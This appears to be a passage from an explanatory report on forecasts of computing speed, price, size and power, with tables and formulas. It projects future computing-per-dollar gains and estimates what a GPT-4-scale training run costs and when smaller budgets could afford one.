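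After using four methods and consulting more than 30 experts, Open Philanthropy judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, a tenfold change in that estimate shifts the projected date for sufficient hardware by about eight years.

Moravec argued that software would follow once researchers had enough computing power. AI programs ran at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers bought cheaper computers as funding shrank. He therefore considered the slow progress of those decades weak evidence of what faster machines could do. When speeds rose in the 1990s, programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

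This shows that too little computing power can hold AI back, but it does not show that enough power will produce a mind. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and expected scientists to learn how the brain works in time. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he showed brain research speeding up without comparing its pace with that of hardware. Bostrom called his own estimate of 15 years for the necessary neuroscience "a wild guess". When Blue Gene/L passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

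These brain comparisons also cover only the speed needed to run a finished mind, not to train one. Moravec did foresee that training would take more computing power. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, learning from large sets of data and passing the results on to many smaller machines. AI companies now work in a similar way, but on a far larger scale. Colossus, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, was 2 million times as fast as his estimate for a brain.

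### A supercomputer in a sugar cube

In November 2010 Bruno Michel of IBM's Zurich laboratory presented Aquasar, a water-cooled computer that filled one rack. Messina (2010), in *Sugar cube size supercomputers*, quotes his plan to shrink such a system in 10 to 15 years: "we're going to have a supercomputer in a sugar cube". He therefore expected it between 2020 and 2025.

Aquasar consisted of water-cooled servers. Michel's team planned to shrink it by stacking processors, which would shorten the distance data has to travel. They had already built a stack of four.

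Heat is the main obstacle to stacking processors. If one layer gives off 100 watts, ten layers give off 1,000 watts through the same top surface, and heat from the bottom has to pass through every layer above it. The team wanted to cool each layer with water flowing between the layers in channels not much thicker than a human hair. The electrical connections between layers would have to cross the water, and The Next Web's *Supercomputers the size of sugar cubes?* (2010) points out that they would need to be waterproof.

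IBM gave Aquasar's peak speed as about 6 teraFLOP/s. An H100 peaks at 34 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Its processor covers 814 square millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so its volume is about 0.6 cubic centimetres. With its memory stacks, the silicon totals roughly 1 cubic centimetre and would fit in a sugar cube. By this measure, the forecast came true in 2022.

The forecast fails if you include the parts a chip needs to run. The H100 is also sold as a slightly slower plug-in card, which measures about 27 × 11 × 4 centimetres. Its volume is 1.2 litres, more than a thousand times that of the silicon. The metal cooler, circuit board and power supply parts take up most of the space, and the card still needs fans in the server to blow air through it. AI chips do use stacked memory, but memory gives off much less heat than a processor. Manufacturers still cool the processors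 from the outside, without water between layers.

The last words of Michel's forecast could also mean that the leading supercomputer of the day would fit in a sugar cube. The leading machine in 2025 was El Capitan, at 1.809 exaFLOP/s according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Matching it would take about 53,000 H100s at their theoretical peak, and their silicon alone would fill about 53 litres.

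El Capitan also uses 29.7 megawatts. If cooling water warmed by 15°C as it passed through the sugar cube, about 470 litres would have to flow through every second to carry away that much heat. An H100's 700 watts would need about 11 millilitres a second. To run at El Capitan's speed on 700 watts, a machine would have to be about 42,000 times as efficient as El Capitan. If the efficiency of the best supercomputers kept doubling every 2.29 years, that improvement would take about 35 years.

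Messina also quotes Michel as expecting a data centre to cost more to run than to build. AI data centres are still far from that. An H100 and its cooling use about $6,700 of electricity in six years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a tenth of the $63,000 that the chip and its share of the servers, network and building cost. Supercomputing centres are closer to what he expected. Atchley, Badia and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting the Future of Supercomputing* that a machine's lifetime electricity bill is approaching its purchase price.

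### Exascale

In 2008 a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, examined whether a supercomputer could reach 1 exaFLOP/s by 2015 on about 20 megawatts. It identified power as the hardest problem, and its most ambitious design would still have needed about 67 megawatts. Atchley and colleagues say the 20-megawatt target was set to limit spending on electricity.

Frontier passed 1 exaFLOP/s in 2022, seven years after the date in the study, with an efficiency close to the target. Atchley and colleagues calculate that leading machines at Oak Ridge would have needed 3,000 megawatts for each exaFLOP/s in 2009, 330 in 2012, 65 in 2018 and 19 in 2022. The largest drop, in 2012, came when the laboratory added GPUs.

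Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) lists the speed and power of all five machines that had reached 1 exaFLOP/s by November 2026. The last column gives speed divided by power.

| Machine | Country | 64-bit speed (exaFLOP/s) | Power (megawatts) | Megawatts per exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
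| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Four of the five use less than 20 megawatts per exaFLOP/s, but only JUPITER Booster keeps its total power below 20 megawatts.

Most scientific programs run at much lower speeds than these figures. The TOP500 organisers also publish a ranking based on HPCG, a test that depends mainly on how fast a machine can move data. LineShine leads that ranking too, at 22 petaFLOP/s, or 1% of its LINPACK speed (TOP500, 2026). It would need to be 45 times faster to reach exascale on this test.

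### Zettascale

A zettaFLOP/s is 10²¹ operations a second, a thousand times an exaFLOP/s. In 2021 Intel announced that it aimed to reach this speed by 2027. Chinese researchers had earlier suggested 2035, with a machine that would use about 100 megawatts.

Intel will almost certainly miss its target date for a zettaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. To reach that speed, LineShine would have to be 455 times as fast, which would take nearly nine doublings. Aurora, which uses Intel's chips, would have to be almost a thousand times as fast. The 500 machines on the November 2026 list had a combined speed of only 19.57 exaFLOP/s, about a fiftieth of a zettaFLOP/s.

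The leading machine's speed would have to double every year to reach zettascale by 2035, the Chinese date. It has doubled about every 1.6 years since 2008, and at that rate it would get there around 2040. Limiting power use would be at least as difficult. A zettascale machine as efficient as JUPITER Booster would need nearly 16 gigawatts. Getting that down to 100 megawatts would require a 158-fold improvement in efficiency, which would take about 17 years at the recent rate.

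Atchley and colleagues, who include staff of supercomputing centres and hardware companies, are more cautious. They expect future supercomputers to exceed 100 exaFLOP/s but give no date. At a doubling time of 1.6 years, the leading machine would reach that speed in about 2035. They also warn that machines have become less reliable as they have grown. The average time between failures fell from around a week on the first petascale systems to a few hours on the first exascale ones. They think this trend cannot be sustained through another thousandfold increase in speed.

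The latest lists show little movement towards either target. LineShine took first place in June 2026, but the top ten did not change in November, and only 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up scarce memory and other components rather than to slower technical progress. The list also omits many of the largest AI machines because their owners have not submitted results.

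### Milestones at lower precision

Zettascale computing has already arrived if measured by the rated speeds of AI chips. An H100 is rated at 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits without sparsity, so about 505,000 of them make a zettaFLOP/s. Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000 in May 2026, or 1.5 zettaFLOP/s. ITPro reports that Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene together had 2.12 million in November, or 4.2 zettaFLOP/s. These totals assume every chip runs at its peak, and a site may not use all its chips as one machine.

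Some companies have used such ratings to claim the milestone. In September 2024 Oracle announced a "zettascale" cloud system of up to 131,072 Blackwell GPUs with a peak of 2.4 zettaFLOP/s. That is about 18 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which these chips reach only at 4-bit precision with sparsity. At 64-bit precision, each GPU would reach about 40 teraFLOP/s and the whole system about 5 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of a zettaFLOP/s.

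The gap would be even wider with GB300s. A system with enough of them to reach 1 zettaFLOP/s at 4 bits would be too slow at 64 bits to make the top 25 of the TOP500 list.

Lux, which Oak Ridge opened to scientists in November 2026, shows the range of figures a single system can have. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its peak speeds, and The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives its result in the 64-bit test.

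| Measure of Lux's speed | ExaFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 4-bit, theoretical | 40 |
| 8-bit, theoretical | 20 |
| 64-bit, theoretical | 0.317 |
| 64-bit, measured | 0.221 |

Lux therefore either passes exascale by a factor of 40 or falls short by a factor of more than four.

Lower precision can still help with scientific work. In the HPL-MxP test, a computer solves equations mostly in low precision, then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s this way, 3.6 times its ordinary score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The gain is modest because the machine has no chips specialised for low precision.

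Programs can also combine several low-precision steps to imitate a 64-bit matrix multiplication. Atchley and colleagues explain that this uses 30–50% of the available memory and does not work for other kinds of calculation. They expect only some scientific programs to benefit.

### Speed, price, size and power

| Forecast | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ operations a second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Met in 2016 at 16 bits, chip only |
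| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in home computers before 2030 | Met in 2025 at 32 bits |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 terabytes of memory in cheap machines in the 2020s | $1,000 buys about 1/3,000 of it |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2019 | Missed; still 250 times too slow in 2023 at 32 bits |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2023 | Missed; 125 times too slow at 32 bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁴ by 2004–2008 | Met by 2005 at 64 bits |
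| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁷ by 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 at 64 bits |
| Cotra, 2020 | Computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | Close so far |
| Michel, 2010 | Aquasar in a sugar cube by 2020–2025 | Met for the silicon, missed for a cooled device |
| DARPA study, 2008 | 1 exaFLOP/s by 2015 on 20 megawatts | Seven years late, close to the power target |
| Intel, 2021 | 1 zettaFLOP/s by 2027 | 455 times too slow at 64 bits; already met at 8 bits |
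| Chinese researchers | 1 zettaFLOP/s by 2035 | Open; behind schedule at 64 bits |
| Atchley and colleagues, 2025 | More than 100 exaFLOP/s, no date | Open |

Forecasts of speed have done best, because designers turned to GPUs and owners bought more chips as progress in ordinary processors slowed.

Price forecasts have depended mostly on the assumed doubling time. Over 18 years, computing per dollar grows 260,000-fold if it doubles every year but only about 150-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. Kurzweil started from the 1990s pace, the fastest on record, and assumed it would accelerate further. Moravec also saw signs of acceleration, but his target was a hundred times lower and his deadline seven years later, so his date could still prove right even if he was wrong about the pace.

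Power consumption and size have improved more slowly than forecasters hoped, because both depend on the energy used per operation. Michel's team understood the problem of heat better than most, but no manufacturer has yet made their cooling method work in a commercial processor.

Memory has fallen furthest behind. Moravec and Bostrom both assumed it would keep pace with speed because it had for fifty years, and Bostrom concluded that forecasters could focus on speed. Anyone who still does so will overestimate what a cheap computer can do with a large AI model.

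## How far the trends can be extrapolated

A forecaster can project the price of computing in two ways. The statistical way is to extend past prices and use the errors of past forecasts to judge how far off the projection could be. The physical way is to work out how small or efficient a transistor can get, and therefore when gains from that source have to end. Over ten years, computing per dollar is projected to rise between about sixfold and sixtyfold, depending on which reasonable trend the forecaster extends.

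### Prices as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

When a cost falls by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm falls by a constant amount. If the cost halves every two and a half years, its natural logarithm falls by 0.28 a year.

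In a random walk, a shock changes the price permanently. If a factory fire makes chips 10% more expensive this year, every later forecast starts from that higher price. Fitting a straight line through past prices instead assumes that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

To make a forecast, they take the average of the last m yearly changes and extend it t years ahead. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of s, the variance of the error in the forecast log cost is:

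s² × (t + t²/m)

The first term, t, comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated trend. The effect of this error grows in proportion to the horizon, so its variance grows with the square of the horizon. A longer record reduces this variance. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. With 15 yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the bracket is 10 + 6.7, or 16.7.

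This formula is exact only if the forecaster already knows s. Estimating s from the same data multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated s², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.17 for fifteen. With three or fewer changes, the expected squared error has no finite value.

Shocks also tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond let a fixed share of each shock recur in the following year. A share of 0.63 matched the errors of past forecasts best. In the example above, this share raises the bracketed term from 16.7 to about 30 and makes the typical error about a third larger.

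The method was tested on past data. Each run of six years of prices was used to forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts. When the formula left out runs of shocks, the squared errors it predicted were only about half as large as the real ones. Longer records gave better forecasts, so the trends seem to have been fairly stable. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

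The test may make the method look better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies with hindsight. They picked technologies that had improved over the whole record, so one that improved and then stalled was more likely to be left out. The share of 0.63 is also uncertain. Estimates for individual technologies average only about 0.25, and most of the records are too short to give a reliable estimate.

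Computing hardware improves quickly but unevenly. In their data the cost of a transistor fell 39% a year, with a yearly noise (s) of 0.24, so a typical shock left the cost about a quarter above or a fifth below what the trend implied. The cost of DRAM fell 36% a year with a noise of 0.38. Faster-improving technologies generally had larger shocks, and a simple line describes the relationship well:

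s ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly fall in log cost

### Wright's law

Wright's law states that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed it in 1936. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that cost varies with cumulative output to the power of −0.849 for transistors and −0.680 for DRAM. Each doubling therefore cuts the cost of transistors by 44% and of DRAM by 38%.

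*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by a formula that assumed costs fall by a constant percentage each year (a generalised Moore's law). A formula that used only the current year's output did worse over short periods. Nordhaus's formula, which combined time and cumulative output, fitted past prices well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

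Wright's law and the constant yearly fall perform almost equally well because cumulative output has usually grown at a steady rate too. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative transistor output grew 79% a year. Wright's law then implies that the cost falls 39% a year, the same rate as the direct trend.

Lafond and colleagues also found a slight advantage for Wright's law in their own test on 51 technologies. But their Wright's law forecasts used the output that manufacturers later achieved. A real forecaster would have to predict output too, and errors in that prediction could easily cancel the advantage.

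The two rules give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If cumulative transistor output grew 34% a year instead of 79%, Wright's law would imply a yearly fall in cost of 22%, while the time trend would still imply 39%. Wright's law is therefore more useful for estimating how a production boom or slump would affect costs, provided that experience causes them to fall. Lafond and colleagues warn that nobody has established this. Causation may partly run the other way, because lower prices lead customers to buy more.

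Wright's law is also awkward to apply to AI chips, because a forecaster has to decide what counts as a unit. The number of chips, the number of transistors and the total FLOP/s have grown at different rates. For an ordinary forecast of computing prices, the time trend is simpler and about as accurate.

### When transistors stop shrinking

Statistical forecasts assume that whatever drove past progress will continue, but transistors cannot shrink forever. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) estimates when this source of progress will end. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, it finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of the growth in speed between 2006 and 2021.

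Epoch AI assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and will probably stop shrinking between that size and 3 nanometres. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors for each. The fewest transistors per core for any GPU in the data was 600,000, and the fewest for a GPU used for AI was about 2.4 million. Epoch AI ran 1,000 projections with different values for these limits. The median dates were about 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of adding cores. The performance of the best GPUs would then level off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

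NVIDIA's RTX 5090 reached the bottom of that range in 2025, at 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The top is 9.5 times as high. Epoch AI found that the 32-bit speed of GPUs doubled every 2.3 years, and at that rate the best GPUs would reach the top in about 2032.

This ceiling applies only to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out matrix units. The GB300 already does 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at 4 bits. The projection also assumes that transistors keep shrinking as fast as they did before 2021. Epoch AI cites another estimate that manufacturers could still fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors into the same area, though the higher figures depend on stacked chips. Between the P100 and the GB300, density rose only fivefold in nine years. At that pace, a 20-fold gain would take 17 years and a 100-fold gain 26, so the limit could arrive well after 2033.

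A ceiling on speed is little help in predicting price. *Predicting GPU Performance* was originally meant to forecast speed per dollar, but its authors found prices too hard to predict, as they explain in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. They also give a figure of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar for a GPU used for three years, which seems to be a mistake. A GPU that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does about 10²² FLOP in three years, so the lower figure would be right only if the GPU cost $1. A $2,000 GPU would provide about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

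### The remaining gains in energy efficiency

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a different limit, the lowest possible energy use of CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in almost all processors. One estimate is based on the energy lost in a chip's wiring, and the other adds up the main energy uses of a processor designed purely for efficiency. Combining the two gives a maximum of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times what chips achieved in 2023.

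The best supercomputers have doubled their efficiency every 2.29 years. At that rate, it would take until about 2041 to reach the 200-fold limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, who aimed only to get within a factor of ten of the true limit. Chips would reach a 20-fold limit in about 2033 and a 2,000-fold limit in about 2048.

The distance to the limit also depends on the starting chip. The GB200's ratings work out to about 8.3 × 10¹² 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 560-fold gain. The H100, the leading chip of 2023, has no 4-bit floating-point hardware, so the figure of 200 presumably involves a conversion from longer numbers. The floor of 0.1 picojoules per operation mentioned earlier is far more pessimistic, at about 470 times the minimum energy that Ho and colleagues consider possible.

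Physics sets a much lower minimum for any computer that erases information. Resetting a bit to zero turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to leave as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this takes at least:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvins (27°C), the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

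A 4-bit operation on the GB200 takes about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 42 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This overstates the gap, because one operation erases many bits. If it erases 100, the GB200 uses about 420,000 times the minimum. Even at Ho and colleagues' limit for CMOS, an operation would use 74,000 times the minimum for a single bit. The limits of CMOS would take effect long before Landauer's limit, so Landauer's limit has almost no bearing on prices in the next 20 years.

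### Progress after the limits

Other devices could keep improving after ordinary transistors stop. Epoch AI's ceiling excludes stacked processors, quantum computers and chips modelled on the brain. Stacking does not by itself make a transistor cheaper, even if engineers solve the heat problem.

Reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it does not have to erase anything. It needs extra memory for the intermediate results, and its circuits have to switch slowly to recover most of their energy. Matching the speed of an ordinary chip would therefore take more hardware, which could make each calculation more expensive even though it used less electricity.

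Old designs can also get cheaper to produce. If a chip stays competitive for ten years instead of two, its maker can spread the design cost over many more units and keep using factories that have already paid for themselves. Competition could lower profit margins too. NVIDIA's margin on the chip makes up about 46% of the price of a GB300 in a full cabinet. If that margin fell to zero, a dollar would buy 1.85 times as much computing. This one-time gain would equal a little over two years of progress at a doubling time of 2.46 years.

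The cost of electricity would eventually limit how far the price of computing could fall. Electricity for an H100 now costs about a tenth as much as the hardware and building. If the hardware and building became 90% cheaper and energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would make up about half of the total cost, and further falls in hardware prices would save much less.

Cotra (2020) expected the price of computing to level off after falling roughly a millionfold, taking into account design and economic improvements as well as shrinking transistors. If the price halved every 2.46 years, that would take about 49 years.

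### Ten years ahead

The past trends described earlier lead to very different projections:

| Past trend | Doubling time | Gain per dollar in ten years | Later cost of a computation that costs $1 million now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 59-fold | $17,000 |
| GPUs used for AI, 2006–2021 | 2.1 years | 27-fold | $37,000 |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 17-fold | $60,000 |
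| Best-value GPUs, 2011–2017 | 3.7 years | 6.5-fold | $154,000 |

The choice of trend alone changes the answer ninefold. None of these choices is unreasonable, because each doubling time comes from real data on GPUs or other AI chips.

The confidence intervals that researchers publish with their trends cover only the uncertainty about the past trend. Epoch AI's 95% interval for all GPUs, for example, corresponds to gains of between 13-fold and 22-fold over ten years. A forecast needs a wider range to allow for future shocks.

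Farmer and Lafond's method gives a rough idea of their size. For a doubling time of 2.46 years, the relationship between trend and noise suggests an s of 0.20 to 0.23, depending on the type of curve used to fit it. With the lower value, 15 years of data and shocks that come in runs, the standard deviation of the error in the log after ten years is:

0.20 × √30 ≈ 1.1

The gain would have about a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of about three of the central forecast, between 6-fold and 50-fold, and a 95% chance of falling between 2-fold and 140-fold. The chance of at least a tenfold gain would be about 68%, and the chance of at least a hundredfold gain about 5%. These odds are only as reliable as the noise figure, which comes from a mixture of technologies and not from GPU prices.

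The top of the two-in-three range is about nine times the bottom, and the range covers three of the four projections in the table. The published trends therefore differ by about as much as the ordinary uncertainty in a ten-year forecast. A forecaster who picks one trend and reports a single number leaves out most of that uncertainty.

The 1.7-year doubling time is the weakest basis for a long forecast because it comes from less than three years of sales. In the formula, the term for error in the trend is 36 for a record of that length, compared with 6.7 for a 15-year record. Epoch AI's 90% interval implies a gain of between 20-fold and 140-fold, even without future shocks.

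Physical limits could make the gains smaller than projected. If gains continued at a doubling time of 2.46 years and then stopped completely in 2033, a dollar would buy about seven times as much computing in 2036 as in 2026, instead of 17 times. A complete stop is unlikely, because recent gains have come more from chip design than from cheaper transistors. But some of the largest design gains were one-time improvements. The 2.46-year doubling time is therefore a sensible central estimate for ten years, but a slower result is more likely than the symmetrical range suggests.

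### A forecast from 2017, checked against 2025

The slowest trend in the table, which AI Impacts found in 2017, allows a test. Extending it to 2025 gives a 4.5-fold gain.

AI chips improved far more than the 2017 trend implied. Over the nine years between the P100 and the GB300, the trend implies a 5.4-fold gain, but the actual gain was 37-fold by Epoch AI's measure, or about 24-fold without the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic. The forecast was too low by a factor of four to seven.

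Coyle and Hampton found the same rate for ordinary GPUs in data through 2021, so that trend held up well for at least several years. The forecast was wrong for AI chips mainly because their computation shifted to matrix units and lower-precision numbers, which AI Impacts' benchmark for graphics cards did not measure.

There were already signs of this change. Google, for example, had designed its own AI chips, called TPUs. AI Impacts considered TPUs but excluded them because they were available only through the cloud, where computing seemed much more expensive than on a purchased GPU.

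Applying Farmer and Lafond's method to about six years of data gives a 95% range of roughly 0.8-fold to 38-fold for the nine years. The actual gain was 37-fold, just inside the upper end. A range this wide is of little use for planning, but including it would have shown readers how uncertain a forecast based on so short a record was.

Extrapolating memory prices can produce an error in the other direction. Someone who applied the long-run DRAM trend in 2011 would have expected prices to fall by about 90% in five years, with a 95% range from a fall of 99% to a rise of about 10%. Flamm's figures for Korean export prices show a slight rise over those years, close to the upper limit. The comparison is approximate because his figures come from a different source than the long-run trend, but it shows that memory prices can stop falling for five years and still be within the normal range of error.

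### What to do with the price rises of 2026

A forecaster can treat a price shock as temporary noise, a lasting delay or a change of trend. Suppose hardware prices in 2026 are 50% higher than the trend implied, which is close to the largest increases in H100 rental prices. The table shows how much computing hardware a dollar would buy in 2036 in each case, compared with what it would have bought in 2026 without the shock.

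| Treatment of the shock | Assumption | Computing per dollar in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Prices return to the old trend | 17-fold |
| Delay | Prices fall at the old rate from the higher level | 11-fold |
| Change of trend | Prices return to the old level, but the doubling time becomes 3.7 years | 6.5-fold |
| Delay and change of trend | Prices stay higher, and the doubling time becomes 3.7 years | 4.3-fold |

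If prices stay higher, the length of the delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(new price ÷ expected price)

If performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, a 50% price increase cancels about 17 months of progress. The 15% increase that server makers announced would cancel six months, and the 75% increase in the price of the DGX Spark would cancel two years.

More expensive materials and other factors had similarly been raising the cost of solar power for several years when Nagy and colleagues made a forecast in 2013. Industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. Nagy and colleagues started their forecast from the long-run trend line rather than the latest price, so it showed a sharp drop in the first year. The rise had not changed the long-run trend. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond still found that solar module prices had fallen by an average of about 10% a year since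 1980.

Under Farmer and Lafond's method, the shock would be a delay, and possibly the start of a larger one. If 63% of a shock recurs the next year, an unexpected 20% rise would on average lead to another 12% on top of the trend. Some evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. Epoch AI's research overview, *AI scaling*, reports a May estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

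The method can also give misleading forecasts from data that end in 2026, because it estimates the trend from only the first and last prices in the record. If the last price in a ten-year record is 50% too high, the estimated doubling time rises from 2.46 to about 2.9 years. The forecast also starts from that higher price, so the shock counts twice, and the projected gain for 2036 falls from 17-fold to about 7-fold. A line fitted to all the years would change much less.

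Supply constraints can cause delays that grow over time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between planning and operation. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's growth puts a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push it to around 2035. This forecast covers how much computing a company can accumulate, so it does not translate directly into a delay in falling prices.

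Prices alone can't quickly show whether the trend has changed. With yearly noise of 0.20, a year with no improvement would happen about once every 12 years even if the doubling time stayed at 2.46 years. Distinguishing that trend from a 3.7-year doubling time with 95% confidence would take about 18 years of data. Forecasters therefore have to look at the causes of a price rise.

For arithmetic, those causes suggest a delay of one or two years, because the memory shortage may ease after 2027 and the newest chips still offer much more speed per dollar than their predecessors. The case for a slower trend is stronger for memory, because memory per dollar fell with the latest generation of chips, and in the previous decade DRAM prices had already gone five years without a lasting fall. Forecasts for work that depends on memory should therefore use a slower trend and a wider range than forecasts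 for arithmetic.

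## Who could afford a large training run, and when

GPT-4 was the most capable language model available when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of about that size on rented chips would now cost about $42 million. Many companies could pay that, but hardly any university department could.

### The bill for one run

With a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, an H100 does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP then works out as follows:

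| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) | 13.9 million |
| Rental bill | 13.9 million × $3 | $42 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 13.9 million ÷ (90 × 24) | 6,400 |
| Purchase price of those chips | 6,400 × $26,000 | $167 million |

The rent is close to H100 rental prices in autumn 2026. Ninety days is also realistic, since Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the original GPT-4 run took 90 to 100 days.

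Servers and a network bring the hardware cost to about $290 million, and a building brings the total to about $405 million. Electricity for the 90 days costs roughly $1.8 million.

Renting suits anyone who needs a single run, but a company that trains models continuously for years still pays less per run if it buys the machine. At the $9,800 a year calculated earlier for owning and powering one H100, 90 days on 6,400 chips cost about $16 million, before interest and staff.

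The rental bill rises to $56 million at 30% utilisation and falls to $33 million at 50%. Hourly H100 prices in October ranged from $2.74 to $5.97, which would put the bill between $38 million and $83 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the bill if utilisation stayed the same and the model could still be trained successfully at the lower accuracy.

Renting newer chips would save little or no money at current prices. On 7 September, when an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 정 reported $6.75 for a B200 and $4.56 for an H200. The B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, so the run would finish sooner on B200s and cost $42 million, compared with $46 million on H100s. It would cost $63 million on H200s, because they do arithmetic no faster than H100s and customers pay more for the extra memory.

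These are small sums for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, more than a hundred times the rental bill. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month in late 2025.

Some organisations outside the AI industry have also trained at close to this scale. Epoch AI lists a model by the Saudi oil company Aramco at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $23 million at the same rates. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $208 million. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model at that scale, and extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

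### Waiting for cheaper hardware

A buyer with less money can wait for the price of computing to fall. If rents fall as fast as hardware improves, the wait is:

years = doubling time × log₂(bill now ÷ budget)

For a budget of $1 million, the cost has to fall 42-fold, which takes 5.4 doublings in computing per dollar. The table shows the wait for four budgets at three of the doubling times found earlier, and how much computing each budget buys now.

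| Budget | FLOP it buys now | Wait at 1.7 years | Wait at 2.46 years | Wait at 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| $1 million | 4.8 × 10²³ | 9 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| $100,000 | 4.8 × 10²² | 15 years | 21 years | 32 years |
| $10,000 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 20 years | 30 years | 44 years |

A medium-sized company or a well-funded laboratory with $1 million to spend could therefore first afford GPT-4's training compute sometime between about 2035 and 2046. Forecasting error widens that range. If prices in the late 2030s were three times as high as the central trend implies, the date would be about four years later. The waits in the bottom two rows are much less certain, because they extend well past the point where transistors may stop shrinking.

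The 2026 rent increases matter less than the choice of trend, because a rise from $2 to $3 an hour adds only about 17 months at a doubling time of 2.46 years.

### Waiting for better methods

Few buyers want 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its own sake. They want a model that can do certain things, so gains in algorithmic efficiency shorten the wait too:

years = ln(bill now ÷ budget) ÷ (ln yearly hardware gain + ln yearly efficiency gain)

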